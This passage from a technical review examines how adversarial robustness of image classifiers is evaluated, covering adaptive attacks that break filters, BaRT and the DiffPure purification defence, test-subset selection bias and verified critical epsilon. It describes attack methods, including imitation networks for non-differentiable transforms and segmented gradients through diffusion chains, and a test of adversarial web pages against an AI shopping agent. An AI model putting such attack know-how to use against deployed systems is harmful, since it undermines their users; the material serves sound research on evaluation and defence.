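Adaptive attackers have mostly defeated simple image filters. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed this for median smoothing two years before Tang and colleagues published, using an attack that treats the filter as part of the model. With the filter in place, the attack still found adversarial examples for every original CIFAR-10 image in the test. On handwritten digits, it needed no larger changes than it did without the filter.

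More recent tests of other simple transformations give similar results. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies JPEG compression to the web pages that an AI shopping agent sees. On 60 pages, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% (5 pages) against one who did. In *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most performance against unaware attackers, but lost more of it under adaptive attacks than added random noise did, because an attacker can model a fixed transformation more easily than a random one.

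Randomness doesn't make a defence safe, however. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) passes each image through a random series of changes such as blurring, noise and compression. Its designers reported very high robustness against a gradient-based attack. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so the attacker trained a small network to imitate each one and used that network's gradient instead.

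Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When the attack used networks trained to imitate the transformations, accuracy was 52.3%. Treating the transformations as if they did nothing lowered it to 36.5%, and using exact gradients wherever they existed lowered it to 25.2%. The imitation networks did worse partly because each could only use pixels fewer than 11 places away, so it could not learn a transformation such as cropping, which moves pixels much further. The researchers then tuned a stronger defence of the same type. A standard attack on randomised defences left it with 70.8% accuracy, and their own attack left it with 6.3%.

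*DRIFT* (2025) reports that the robustness scores of JPEG compression and BaRT fall close to zero under adaptive attacks on four networks. The paper proposes a competing defence, so its result warrants some caution, but it agrees with the other results.

None of these scores is for anisotropic diffusion on its own. Its formula is smooth, so an attacker could compute the gradient directly, and it probably wouldn't hold up much better than a median filter. It is less clear how well more elaborate test-time defences work. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined defences that run an optimisation for each new input. They found that none significantly improved on ordinary fixed defences, though they still regard the approach as promising. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a defence of this type, fairly points out that a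 bad evaluation of such a defence doesn't prove that it is useless.

### Photographs that are hard to attack

Pestana and colleagues' 2021 experiment started with the images instead of the defences. They used the keyword search of the photo-sharing site Flickr to download 1,000 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All were from the previous two years, which made it unlikely that any had been in ImageNet's training data. The researchers then applied two filters:

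- They kept a photograph only if three networks, DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, all gave it the correct label. This left 434,337 photographs.
- They attacked each of those with PGD at ε = 0.01 and kept it only if all three undefended networks still gave the correct label. This left 15,554, or 3.6% of the photographs that had passed the first filter.

They named the resulting dataset ImageNet-R, with R for "robust". It is unrelated to the better-known ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings and toys.

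The remaining photographs are spread very unevenly over the classes. Only 604 of the 1,000 classes have any, and half of those have seven or fewer. Scores on this collection therefore partly reflect a different mix of objects.

The researchers drew three sets of 5,000 photographs from the collection and compared them with three random sets of 5,000 ImageNet validation images. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, three undefended networks resisted the attack on between 0% and 0.7% of the random images. On the selected photographs, VGG-16 resisted it on 54%, ResNet-50 on 99.8% and DenseNet-121 on 100%. The published results for two of the three selected sets are identical in every entry, which looks like a copying error, so there are probably only two independent results.

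ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 score near 100% because the researchers removed every photograph on which these networks had failed. The researchers did not use VGG-16 to select photographs. Another comparison in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* includes three more networks that were not used in the selection, and two defences, BaRT and ResUpNet. The same group introduced ResUpNet in 2020. It uses a neural network to repair an image's brightness while leaving its colours alone. The table gives accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01.

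| Network | Used in selection | Other photographs, no defence | Other, BaRT | Other, ResUpNet | Selected photographs, no defence | Selected, BaRT | Selected, ResUpNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | 0% | 5.9% | 28.0% | 99.8% | 93.9% | 86.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | yes | 0% | 13.0% | 37.0% | 100% | 95.9% | 90.6% |
| Inception-v3 | yes | 0% | 5.1% | 9.6% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
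| VGG-16 | no | 0% | 1.1% | 12.0% | 54.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| MobileNet | no | 0% | 4.4% | 15.6% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| ShuffleNet | no | 0% | 1.7% | 12.5% | 41.3% | 48.4% | 66.7% |
| MNASNet | no | 0% | 2.9% | 20.3% | 57.9% | 61.4% | 70.2% |

Inception-v3's score of 87.2% is hard to explain. If it was used to select the photographs at this budget, it should score close to 100% on them, as the other two models do. The researchers may have run the attack again with different settings, but they don't explain the gap, so it is safest to draw no conclusion from that row.

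The last four rows matter most because those networks had no part in the selection. Without any defence, they still classified 41 to 58% of the selected photographs correctly under attack, and none of the others. Photographs that are hard to attack on one network therefore tend to be hard to attack on others, but about half of those that survived on all three networks used for selection did not survive on a fourth.

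The comparison sets have faults. The random images come from ImageNet and the selected ones from Flickr, so the gap between their scores could partly reflect the source. The "other photographs" in the table also come from Flickr, but Pestana and colleagues call them non-robust, so they may have been picked from the failures. There may also be as few as 64 of them, because all seven networks' accuracies on the unaltered versions are multiples of 1/64 to the printed precision, which would be unlikely in a set of 5,000. Even with only 64 images, a true score of 41% would almost never produce a result of zero.

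### How the selected photographs affect defences

At ε = 0.01, the ranking of the two defences on ResNet-50 depends on the choice of photographs. ResUpNet scores 86.0% to BaRT's 93.9% on the selected photographs, but 28.0% to BaRT's 5.9% on the others. The ranking also reverses on DenseNet-121. On the selected photographs, both networks do best with no defence, because they already label nearly all of these images correctly. A defence can therefore correct very few errors, and it sometimes introduces new ones.

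The selection rule produces this reversal. At ε = 0.02, twice the budget used for selection, ResUpNet again beats BaRT on the selected photographs, by 83.9% to 57.2% on ResNet-50. On the four networks not used in the selection, ResUpNet leads on both kinds of photograph at ε = 0.01.

Those four networks are also the best test of the claim that hard-to-attack photographs are "defense-friendly", meaning that a defence can more easily restore their labels after a successful attack. High defended scores alone don't show this, because many of the selected photographs never needed a defence. On the selected photographs, VGG-16 scores 69.2% with ResUpNet and 54.3% without it. That gain of 14.9 points is only slightly more than the 12.0 points ResUpNet added on the others.

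At ε = 0.04, where the networks classify few attacked photographs correctly without a defence, the difference is much clearer. ResUpNet raised VGG-16's accuracy from 11.2% to 59.9% on the selected photographs and from 0% to 6% on the others. Across all four networks, it added 49 to 57 points on the selected photographs and at most 6 on the others. BaRT added 9 to 16 points on the selected photographs and at most 2 on the others. A defence would therefore look far more effective if tested mainly on photographs like the selected ones than on ordinary ones, even with a network that was not used to select them.

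However, the defended scores are weak evidence about adaptive attackers. With ResUpNet in place, VGG-16 labelled 61.1% of the selected photographs correctly when they were unaltered and 69.2% after the PGD attack. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the second figure is not a true robust accuracy. ResUpNet was trained on many attacked images, so it may work better on them than on unaltered ones. BaRT has the weakness that Sitawarin and colleagues exposed. The gap between the two kinds of photograph is real for the attacks that Pestana and colleagues used, but an adaptive attack might make it much smaller.

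### Predicting which photographs survive

Pestana and colleagues also tried to predict, from the image alone, which photographs would survive an attack. They trained classifiers to distinguish the 15,554 photographs that had survived from an equal number of others, so random guessing would be right half the time.

One group of programs used only 72 measures of texture, such as how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness. The best of these was right 75.0% of the time, and photographs with smoother textures tended to be harder to attack. Neural networks that used the whole image reached about 88%. The uneven mix of classes may have helped them, since no images from 396 of the classes survived attack and recognising the object is therefore already a clue.

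The researchers repeated the test after attacking the photographs. The best texture-based program's accuracy fell only to 73.1%, while two of the three neural networks fell to about 67%. But the accuracies given for those two networks are inconsistent with their reported precision and recall, which would imply an accuracy of at least 73% for any mix of photographs. The conclusion that texture measures are more robust to attack is therefore doubtful.

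An accuracy of 88% on an evenly split set is less impressive when survivors are rare. Only 3.6% of the 434,337 photographs survive. If someone ran the best network on all of them and kept only those it flagged, about 18% of the kept photographs would be survivors, based on the network's published precision and recall. That is a fivefold increase, and it would require no attacks on those photographs. A researcher could therefore select photographs by their likely outcome before testing any of them, and could do a mild version of this without noticing, for example by preferring clear, simple pictures.

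How long people must look at an image before they recognise the object may also predict how vulnerable models are to attacks on that image. *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* builds on measurements of this viewing time, which also showed that ImageNet's test images are heavily skewed towards ones that people recognise quickly. If quickly recognised images are also more resistant to attack, even the full ImageNet test set is a fairly easy selection of the world's images.

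### Whether researchers have hand-picked test images

These experiments show that selection can inflate scores, but they don't show that anyone has published scores inflated this way. Pestana and colleagues allege in the conclusion of their 2021 paper that some work on defences has used hand-picked images to report a defence accuracy near 100%, but they name no paper. Tang and colleagues also name none, and write only that their results may cast doubt on earlier work with small or unpublished test sets.

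The accusation may refer to a fairly ordinary practice. In 2020, Pestana and colleagues reported that some researchers use only images with a clean accuracy of 100%, or at least above 80%. Tang and colleagues did the same and said so. If the 10,844 validation images they left out counted as failures, anisotropic diffusion's score would fall from 72.2% to 56.5%. But this is the mild form of selection described earlier, and a reader who knows the clean accuracy can correct for it.

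A search of preprints found no documented case of researchers choosing test images for a defence paper by how their defence performed on them. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an outsider would have to rerun the defence on the missing images to notice.

Researchers who classify time series, such as heartbeats or sensor readings, have the same problem. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a large public collection of datasets and quotes papers that report results on only some of them, such as 48 out of 85, without explaining why. The paper says there is no way to tell whether those choices were innocent. It shows how selection can mislead by testing a deliberately poor method, which discards the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. The method beat the standard one on all twenty datasets picked for the purpose, but was clearly worse on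 the whole archive.

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on a collection of standard datasets and compared their rankings on every possible small selection. With the right four datasets, 46% of the methods (6 of the 13) could rank first and 77% could finish in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%, and with six, 77% could still reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. Roque and colleagues also count careless or random choices of a few datasets as cherry-picking, so these figures show how often a flattering choice exists, without measuring how often anyone has made one on purpose.

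## Random subsets in experiments and in published evaluations

Two random subsets of images rarely give the same score. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak et al., 2021) reports differences of up to 12.5 percentage points between random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images. That is the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 10,000 draws, whereas an evaluator normally makes only one. The difference is therefore consistent with the margin of about three points that the standard error formula gives for 1,000 images.

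### Adversarial examples that transfer

The experiment was about transfer, which is when an adversarial example made using one model also fools a different model. Transfer matters to attackers because they can prepare images on their own network and then try them on a system they cannot inspect. Tang and colleagues tested smoothing filters in a similar way, making their attack images against a network without the filter.

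Ozbulak and colleagues used seven ImageNet classifiers, including SqueezeNet, VGG-16 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches. They kept the 19,025 images that all seven networks labelled correctly and ran three attacks, including PGD, on them. This produced 825,005 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one they were made on. With three attacks per image and 42 ordered pairs of networks, there were about 2.4 million chances to transfer, so about a third succeeded if each success counts once per pair.

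The transfer rate depended heavily on the pair of networks. According to the slides for the conference talk, 3,755 of the PGD images (20%) transferred from SqueezeNet to VGG-16. The rate from ViT-B to ViT-L was 44.7%, perhaps because those two networks share a design.

These figures are attack success rates on a second network, not robust accuracies. The same sampling formulas apply because each image has a fixed result of 0 or 1 for a given attack and pair of networks.

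### Drawing 1,000 images 10,000 times

The researchers used their full results to simulate smaller studies. They drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, calculated the share that transferred, and repeated this 10,000 times. For PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L, the share averaged 44.7% and ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%, which is the 12.5-point difference in the paper's abstract.

If 1,000 images are drawn from 19,025 and the rate is 44.7%, the standard error is 1.53 points, so about 95% of draws should fall between 41.7% and 47.7%. The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws from a normal curve are on average 7.7 standard errors apart, which here is 11.8 points. The observed gap of 12.5 points is well within the range that chance would produce.

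The gap between the extremes also depends on how many draws someone makes:

| Random draws of 1,000 images | Expected gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 |

The row for two draws is closest to what happens in practice, when two research groups each test their own random 1,000 images. Their scores for the same attack would usually be within about 4 points of each other. The chance of a 12.5-point difference would be less than one in 100 million.

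One supplementary table contains a gap of 13.6 points for PGD, larger than the maximum given in the abstract. A gap that wide would occur by chance in only about 1% of such tests, even at a transfer rate of 50%, where sampling error is greatest. But there are up to 126 combinations of attack and network pair, so one such result is not surprising.

The paper's title says that the selection of images heavily influences results, but the 12.5-point gap only weakly supports this. The gap would be just as large if someone shuffled the 19,025 successes and failures among the images, because the error of a random draw doesn't depend on which images succeed. For the SqueezeNet to VGG-16 pair, where the success rate is 20%, the same test should give a gap of about 9.4 points, but the smaller gap would not mean that images differ less from one another for that pair.

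### Fragile images

A separate part of the study shows that images differ in how easily their predicted labels change. Ozbulak and colleagues added noise to the images or changed their contrast, without running an attack. They called an image fragile if its predicted label changed, and found 9,615 fragile images and 9,410 others.

Adversarial examples made from fragile images transferred more often than those made from hard images, and the slides describe the difference as large. An image whose label changes under random noise is probably already close to the boundary between two labels, which would explain the difference. The supplementary tables have columns for easy and hard images, but they split the images differently, using a ratio of confidence values.

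The result matters mainly for deliberate or careless selection. Someone could sort images by fragility without running any attacks, and either half of the sorted images would be large enough to fill a subset of 1,000 many times over. Pestana and colleagues' texture measures would allow the same kind of sorting.

Fragility affects the score much less when the images are drawn at random. A random 1,000 of these images would contain about 505 fragile ones, and 95% of draws would be within 30 of that number. If fragile images transferred 30 percentage points more often than the others (an invented figure), an extra 30 fragile images would raise the score by only 0.9 points, while a subset made up entirely of fragile images would score about 15 points above the full set.

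### Average perturbation size

Researchers also compare attacks by how much they change an image, since a smaller change is harder to notice. Ozbulak and colleagues measured the L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the L∞ size, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. Between the most extreme draws of 1,000 images, the average L2 size differed by up to 1.01 and the average L∞ size by up to 0.03, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale. For comparison, changing every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by 0.01 gives an L2 size of about 3.9.

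An L∞ difference of 0.03 is about 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which is the whole perturbation budget in many tests on CIFAR-10. However, these differences are again between the extremes of 10,000 draws. Dividing them by 7.7 gives a standard error of about 0.13 for the average L2 size and about one step for the average L∞ size. These estimates are rough, because a few images that need very large changes could push the extremes further apart.

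Unlike the gap in transfer rates, these gaps show how much the images differ in the size of change they need. The average of a set of 0s and 1s determines their spread, but this isn't true of perturbation sizes. If every image needed the same size of change, every draw would give the same average. In a typical draw for the two transformers, about 447 of the 1,000 images transferred. If the average L2 size covers only those, a standard error of 0.13 implies that the sizes for individual images have a standard deviation of nearly 3. Researchers who compare two attacks by average size should therefore run both on the same images, or at least report a standard error calculated from the sizes themselves.

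### The 512 images used for diffusion purification

Ozbulak and colleagues also counted how many images earlier ImageNet studies had used and found that 1,000 was the most common number. Researchers use fewer when attacks require a lot of computation. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used 512, and several later papers did the same.

Nie and colleagues' defence, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. DiffPure adds enough random noise to an image to mask the attacker's changes. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. An attacker who accounts for this whole process has to run the diffusion network 50 to 150 times for each step of the attack. Nie and colleagues therefore measured robust accuracy on a fixed random subset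 of 512 test images, both for DiffPure and for most of its competitors. They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set.

Nie and colleagues also checked their 512-image subset, which few papers do. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists full-test-set scores under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. Nie and colleagues reran AutoAttack on 25 of the listed defences using only the 512 images. For 16 of the 25, the two scores differed by less than 1.5 points, and the largest difference was 3.0. Theory predicts differences of this size, since a score of 60% on 512 random images has a 95% margin of about 4 points. All 25 differences fall within their margins.

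The 25 comparisons are not independent, however, because defences tested on the same 512 images are all affected by which images were drawn. On CIFAR-10 with the usual 8/255 budget, 10 of 11 defences scored higher on the subset than on the full set, and the average increase across all 11 was 1.2 points. All four ImageNet defences also scored higher on their subset, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. The comparisons therefore show that two draws, one from each dataset, were fairly typical but slightly easier than the full sets.

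Nie and colleagues also write that the relative performance of the methods stayed the same on the subset, which is nearly true. The 25 defences form 49 pairs that share a dataset, a network design and a type of budget. On the subset, 46 of these pairs keep their order and the other three reverse it. WideResNet, in the table below, is a common family of image classifiers, and the two numbers after the name are the network's depth and width.

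| CIFAR-10 test | Leader on the full set: full set, subset | Runner-up on the full set: full set, subset |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, L∞ budget | 60.75%, 61.72% | 60.04%, 62.11% |
| WideResNet-28-10, L2 budget | 66.44%, 66.41% | 66.09%, 67.77% |
| WideResNet-70-16, L2 budget | 80.53%, 79.88% | 80.42%, 80.86% |

All three pairs are less than one point apart on the full set. On the subset, the defence that scores lower on the full set leads by two, seven and five images. A subset of 512 images can reliably separate defences that are many points apart, but it cannot rank defences this close.

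### Why the images need to be shared

Most pairs kept their order because both defences were tested on the same images, so much, but not all, of the sampling error cancelled out. On CIFAR-10, for example, the subset raised one defence's score by 3.0 points and lowered another's by 0.1, which shrank the gap between them from 6.6 points to 3.5.

In DiffPure's closest comparisons, the order of the two defences reverses if DiffPure's score on a subset of images is compared with the competitor's published score on the full test set. With an L2 budget, DiffPure on the smaller WideResNet scored 78.58% on the 512 images. The best competing defence without extra training data scored 78.32% on the same images and 78.80% on the full test set. On the larger WideResNet, DiffPure scored 80.60% on the subset, while the competitor scored 80.86% on the subset and 80.42% on the full set. The differences on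 the subset amount to one or two images, so neither order is strong evidence of which defence is more robust.

DiffPure's largest reported lead on ImageNet, 7.68 points, comes from a mixed comparison like this. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on their 512 images but copied the competitor's score of 35.50% from another paper. All four defences they ran on the ImageNet subset scored higher there than on the full set, by 1.6 points on average. The true lead was therefore probably somewhat smaller, even under the same attack.

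A copied score can also come from different attack code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from any of them. APGD, a version of PGD that AutoAttack includes, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one software library's code and 26% with another's. The number of restarts and the choice of loss function often explain such differences. Even if two groups use the same 512 images, their scores are not comparable when one group runs a much weaker version of the attack.

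### What the check could not show about DiffPure

Unlike the 25 defences in the check, DiffPure did not already have a full-set score, so nobody could see how much its score differed between the subset and the full set. Sampling theory gives a reasonable estimate of that difference for a random subset, and the check adds little to that estimate.

The check is also a poor guide to DiffPure's lead over the other networks. The others were made robust through training, so they may tend to fail on similar images. DiffPure works differently and may fail on different images, which would make its lead vary more from one random subset to the next.

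DiffPure's published score on the smaller WideResNet was 70.64% ± 0.39 under AutoAttack with the 8/255 budget. Because the 512 images were fixed, the ± 0.39 does not include the error from choosing them. That choice adds a standard error of about 2 points, or a 95% margin of 3.8 points. Readers who took ± 0.39 as the full uncertainty would have overestimated the score's precision about fivefold.

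Wang found that a paired difference typically varies about as much as a single score, which gives a rough margin of about 4 points for judging DiffPure's leads. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure led the best comparable defence by 5.4 points, which is more than the margin. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, it led by 3.0 points (40.93% against 37.89%), which is within the margin. The choice of images could therefore plausibly explain the ImageNet lead but probably not the CIFAR-10 lead.

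### Why DiffPure's score later fell

The larger lead disappeared in later evaluations. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-examined how researchers had tested such defences and recommended a more reliable procedure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later work found the gains had been overestimated, with one estimate falling from 70.64% to 45.83%. Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack gave 42.75%. Both 45.83% and 42.75% are below 59.18%, the lowest score among the six competitors that Nie and colleagues had tested on the same WideResNet.

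DiffPure's score fell by 25 points or more, which is more than different test images could cause, though they might account for a few of those points. For the same defence and attack, two separate random subsets of 512 images would usually give scores within 6 points of each other. Even the highest and lowest scores from 10,000 such subsets would be only about 16 points apart.

Stronger attacks explain the rest. Computing the gradient through the whole denoising process normally requires storing every intermediate step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this storage by solving a second equation. They checked their method on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, where the error shrank as the steps got smaller, but that example is far simpler than a deep network processing a picture. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes attacks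 that instead compute the gradient through the full denoising chain one segment at a time, which limits the memory needed. It concludes that such attacks can break diffusion-based defences.

Direct comparisons of attacks support the same conclusion. In *DiffAttack* (2023), a related purification defence had 76.56% robust accuracy under an older attack and 63.28% under the paper's new attack, with the same budget and type of network. Du and colleagues compared two attacks on another defence using the same images, so different images cannot explain the gap in scores there either.

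*ADBM* kept to 512 images and used more computation to attack each one, repeating its attack on DiffPure three times. For DiffPure, this was a better use of computing time than testing all 10,000 images with the weak attack, which would have removed a sampling margin of about 4 points but left an error of 25 points.

### Subset sizes in recent evaluations

Researchers still commonly test 512 images. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) follows DiffPure's settings, using a fixed random subset of 512 images and reporting the average and standard deviation over five runs. As with DiffPure, the standard deviation leaves out the error from choosing the images, because every run uses the same ones. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which proposes another purification defence, also tests 512 randomly sampled images, citing the computation that adaptive attacks require.

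*Divide and Conquer* adds that its subset is the same as in two earlier papers. This could mean the same image files or only the same number of randomly chosen images. If the files are the same, readers can compare defences across the papers with the precision of a paired test, as long as the attacks also match. If each group drew its own 512 images, a 5-point difference between two papers could easily be due to chance.

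If papers all reuse the same 512 images and those images are slightly easier than the rest, every paper will overstate robust accuracy, and averaging over many papers won't correct the error. Researchers who try several settings on these images and keep the best will also get scores that are somewhat too high.

Some tests use far fewer images. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress images, and includes two limited attacks on a diffusion-based defence. One attack used 100 images. The other ran 100 steps of PGD on 64 images that the defended model had labelled correctly, and the model never mislabelled 9 of them (14.1%) during the attack. The 95% Wilson interval for this share is about 8% to 25%. The share equals 100% minus the attack success rate, and it is higher than robust accuracy over all images would be, because it excludes images that the model mislabelled before the attack.

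Counting an image as a failure after a single wrong label is harsh on a random defence. The paper notes that such a defence sometimes mislabels an image it otherwise gets right. If it did so 2% of the time on every image, whatever the attacker did, only about 13% of images would avoid a wrong label over 100 independent tries. The 14.1% may therefore reflect the defence's own randomness as well as the attack.

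This test ran for two days on two A100s, which are data-centre processors, and each processor handled 16 images per day. At that rate, one processor would take 32 days to test 512 images and about 21 months to test 10,000.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, the 2026 study of AI shopping agents, tested its main defences on 60 web pages and two others, SSNI and DiffCAP, on 20 of those pages. It prints an interval beside each score, so readers can see how little 20 pages can establish:

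| Defence | Pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 60 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) |
| Added noise | 60 | 39.6% (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1% (5.0 to 20.0) |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% (25.0 to 65.0) | 30.0% (10.0 to 50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% (10.0 to 45.0) | 10.0% (0.0 to 25.0) |

Under the adaptive attack, SSNI's score is more than three times that of JPEG compression. But SSNI's 30% is only six of 20 pages, and the other 40 pages may be harder or easier than those 20. Comparing the two defences on the 20 pages they share would remove that difference, though so few pages would still reveal only a very large advantage.

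## Measurements of how robust each input is

The experiments described above recorded one result per image at a fixed budget. Researchers can also measure each image's critical ε, the largest budget at which the model provably stays correct on it. Because this measurement uses proofs, a weak attack cannot inflate it as one did DiffPure's score. But the proofs take a lot of computation and so far work well only for small networks.

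### Finding the critical ε of one image

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a budget, and tries to prove that no permitted change to the image alters the label. It first calculates limits on the network's outputs across all permitted changes. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case within these limits, the proof is finished. If the limits are too loose to prove this, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as one where a unit is active and one where it is inactive, and calculates tighter limits for each. A complete verifier continues until it finds either a proof or an adversarial example. This may take far too long, because the number of cases can double with each split.

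Each answer applies to only one budget, so finding the critical ε takes several queries. Binary search keeps the number of queries small, and it works because an adversarial example that fits within one budget also fits within every larger one.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), searched 200 budgets from 0.001 to 0.399, spaced 0.002 apart, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. For an invented image with a critical ε of 0.064, an ordinary binary search would go like this:

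| Query | Budget | Verifier finds | Range left for the critical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | adversarial example | 0 to 0.199 |
| 2 | 0.099 | adversarial example | 0 to 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.049 | proof | 0.049 to 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.073 | adversarial example | 0.049 to 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.061 | proof | 0.061 to 0.073 |
| 6 | 0.067 | adversarial example | 0.061 to 0.067 |
| 7 | 0.063 | proof | 0.063 to 0.067 |
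| 8 | 0.065 | adversarial example | 0.063 to 0.065 |

The researchers record the lower end of the range, which is 0.063 here. If the last two queries had both hit the one-hour time limit, the range would have stayed at 0.061 to 0.067, and they would have recorded 0.061.

In practice, the queries ran two at a time, at different budgets. A proof of robustness at the larger budget makes the smaller query unnecessary, and an adversarial example at the smaller budget makes the larger one unnecessary. Each image took about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time on average. At that rate, one processor core would need about four years to measure one network on all 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

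### Twelve networks on the same digits

Bosman and colleagues measured the robustness of 12 small, undefended MNIST networks on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. For each network, they left out the images it misclassified. Timeouts and memory errors widened the final range for only 61 of the 2,301 network-image pairs.

The networks' average critical ε on test images ran from 0.027 to 0.068, or about 7 to 17 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Images also differed widely within each network, as these figures for five of the networks on training images show:

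| Network | Mean critical ε | Standard deviation | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu_9_200 | 0.072 | 0.038 | 0.003 |
| net_256x4 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| net_256x6 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| net_256x2 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| nn | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

For 11 of the 12 networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. A log-normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the values for relu_9_200 has 5% of images below 0.028 and 5% above 0.144, a fivefold difference.

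"Consistent with" is a fairly weak claim here. The researchers used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the proposed curve. With about 100 images, only a large gap is statistically significant. When they measured 400 more training images for five of the networks, the test rejected the log-normal curve. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values. It's at least as likely that the curve is only roughly right and that 100 images were too few to show this.

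The log-normal curve may fit worst for the most easily attacked images. The curve fitted to relu_9_200 would put fewer than one image in a million below 0.005, yet the lowest of the 95 values was 0.003, although a timeout could have produced that value.

### What the correlation between networks allows

If the same images were hard for every network, a biased subset would raise or lower all scores together. Bosman and colleagues checked whether networks share hard images using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two networks' critical ε values order the images. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

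On training images, the correlation averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.18 to 0.82 over the 66 pairs of networks. On test images, it averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. The abstract's description of the correlation as strong fits some pairs, but the average on test images is moderate at best. The researchers suggest that the correlation is higher on training images because training makes networks treat those images alike. Both averages are based on about 100 images, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

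Networks of similar design tended to agree more. The 0.82 came from two networks with six layers each, of 100 and 200 units.

These correlations determine how much someone could change a comparison between networks by choosing the inputs. For example, if two hypothetical networks each stay correct under attack on 5,000 of 10,000 inputs, and the logarithms of their critical ε follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation determines how many inputs both networks get right under attack.

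| Rank correlation on test images | Both succeed | Only the first succeeds | Second network's score on the first one's 5,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (lowest pair) | 2,720 | 2,280 | 54% |
| 0.39 (average) | 3,160 | 1,840 | 63% |
| 0.72 (highest pair) | 3,820 | 1,180 | 76% |

At the average correlation, someone could report 100% for both networks by testing only on the 3,160 inputs where both succeed. Testing on the first network's 5,000 successes would give 100% for the first and 63% for the second, and testing on the 1,840 inputs where only the first succeeds would give 100% and 0%. A higher correlation makes it easier to inflate both networks' scores and harder to favour one, but even the most similar pair has more than a thousand inputs where only the first succeeds.

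None of the 12 networks has a defence, so applying these correlations to defences is partly guesswork. Two defences that work in different ways, such as a purifier and a specially trained network, may well agree less than two undefended networks do. Tang and colleagues' smoothing filters agreed much more, but those filters are similar to one another and were all used with the same classifier.

### Differences between classes

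Someone can also raise a score by choosing which classes to test, without looking at individual images. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (2024), measured three of the 12 networks on 100 test images and 100 training images of each digit. On test images, the critical ε values differed significantly between the two digits in 33, 36 and 38 of the 45 possible pairs, depending on the network. Chance alone would produce about two such pairs per network.

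One network could also be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit, so changing the mix of digits could favour either network. Among sixes, the images that were easiest to attack on one network were often not the easiest on another. Tang and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern across ImageNet classes with their filters. Stratifying the sample by class removes the bias caused by the mix of classes.

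The study also measured how much an image of a nine must change before the network gives it a particular wrong label. The amount depended heavily on the label. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants a specific wrong label, the choice of target labels can therefore also affect the robustness score.

In the study of 12 networks, which used 100 images, critical ε did not differ significantly between training and test images for any network. With about 1,000 images of each kind, one of the three networks tested did show a significant difference.

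### Adversarially trained and larger networks

Adversarial training is a common defence in which a network is trained on attacked images. Bosman and colleagues retrained relu_4_1024, the MNIST network with the highest median critical ε, this way using two different attacks. Its average critical ε on test images rose from about 0.07 to 0.22 with a single-step attack and to 0.29 with PGD. The PGD version classified only 78% of unaltered test images correctly, down from 94%, and its average excludes the images it misclassified.

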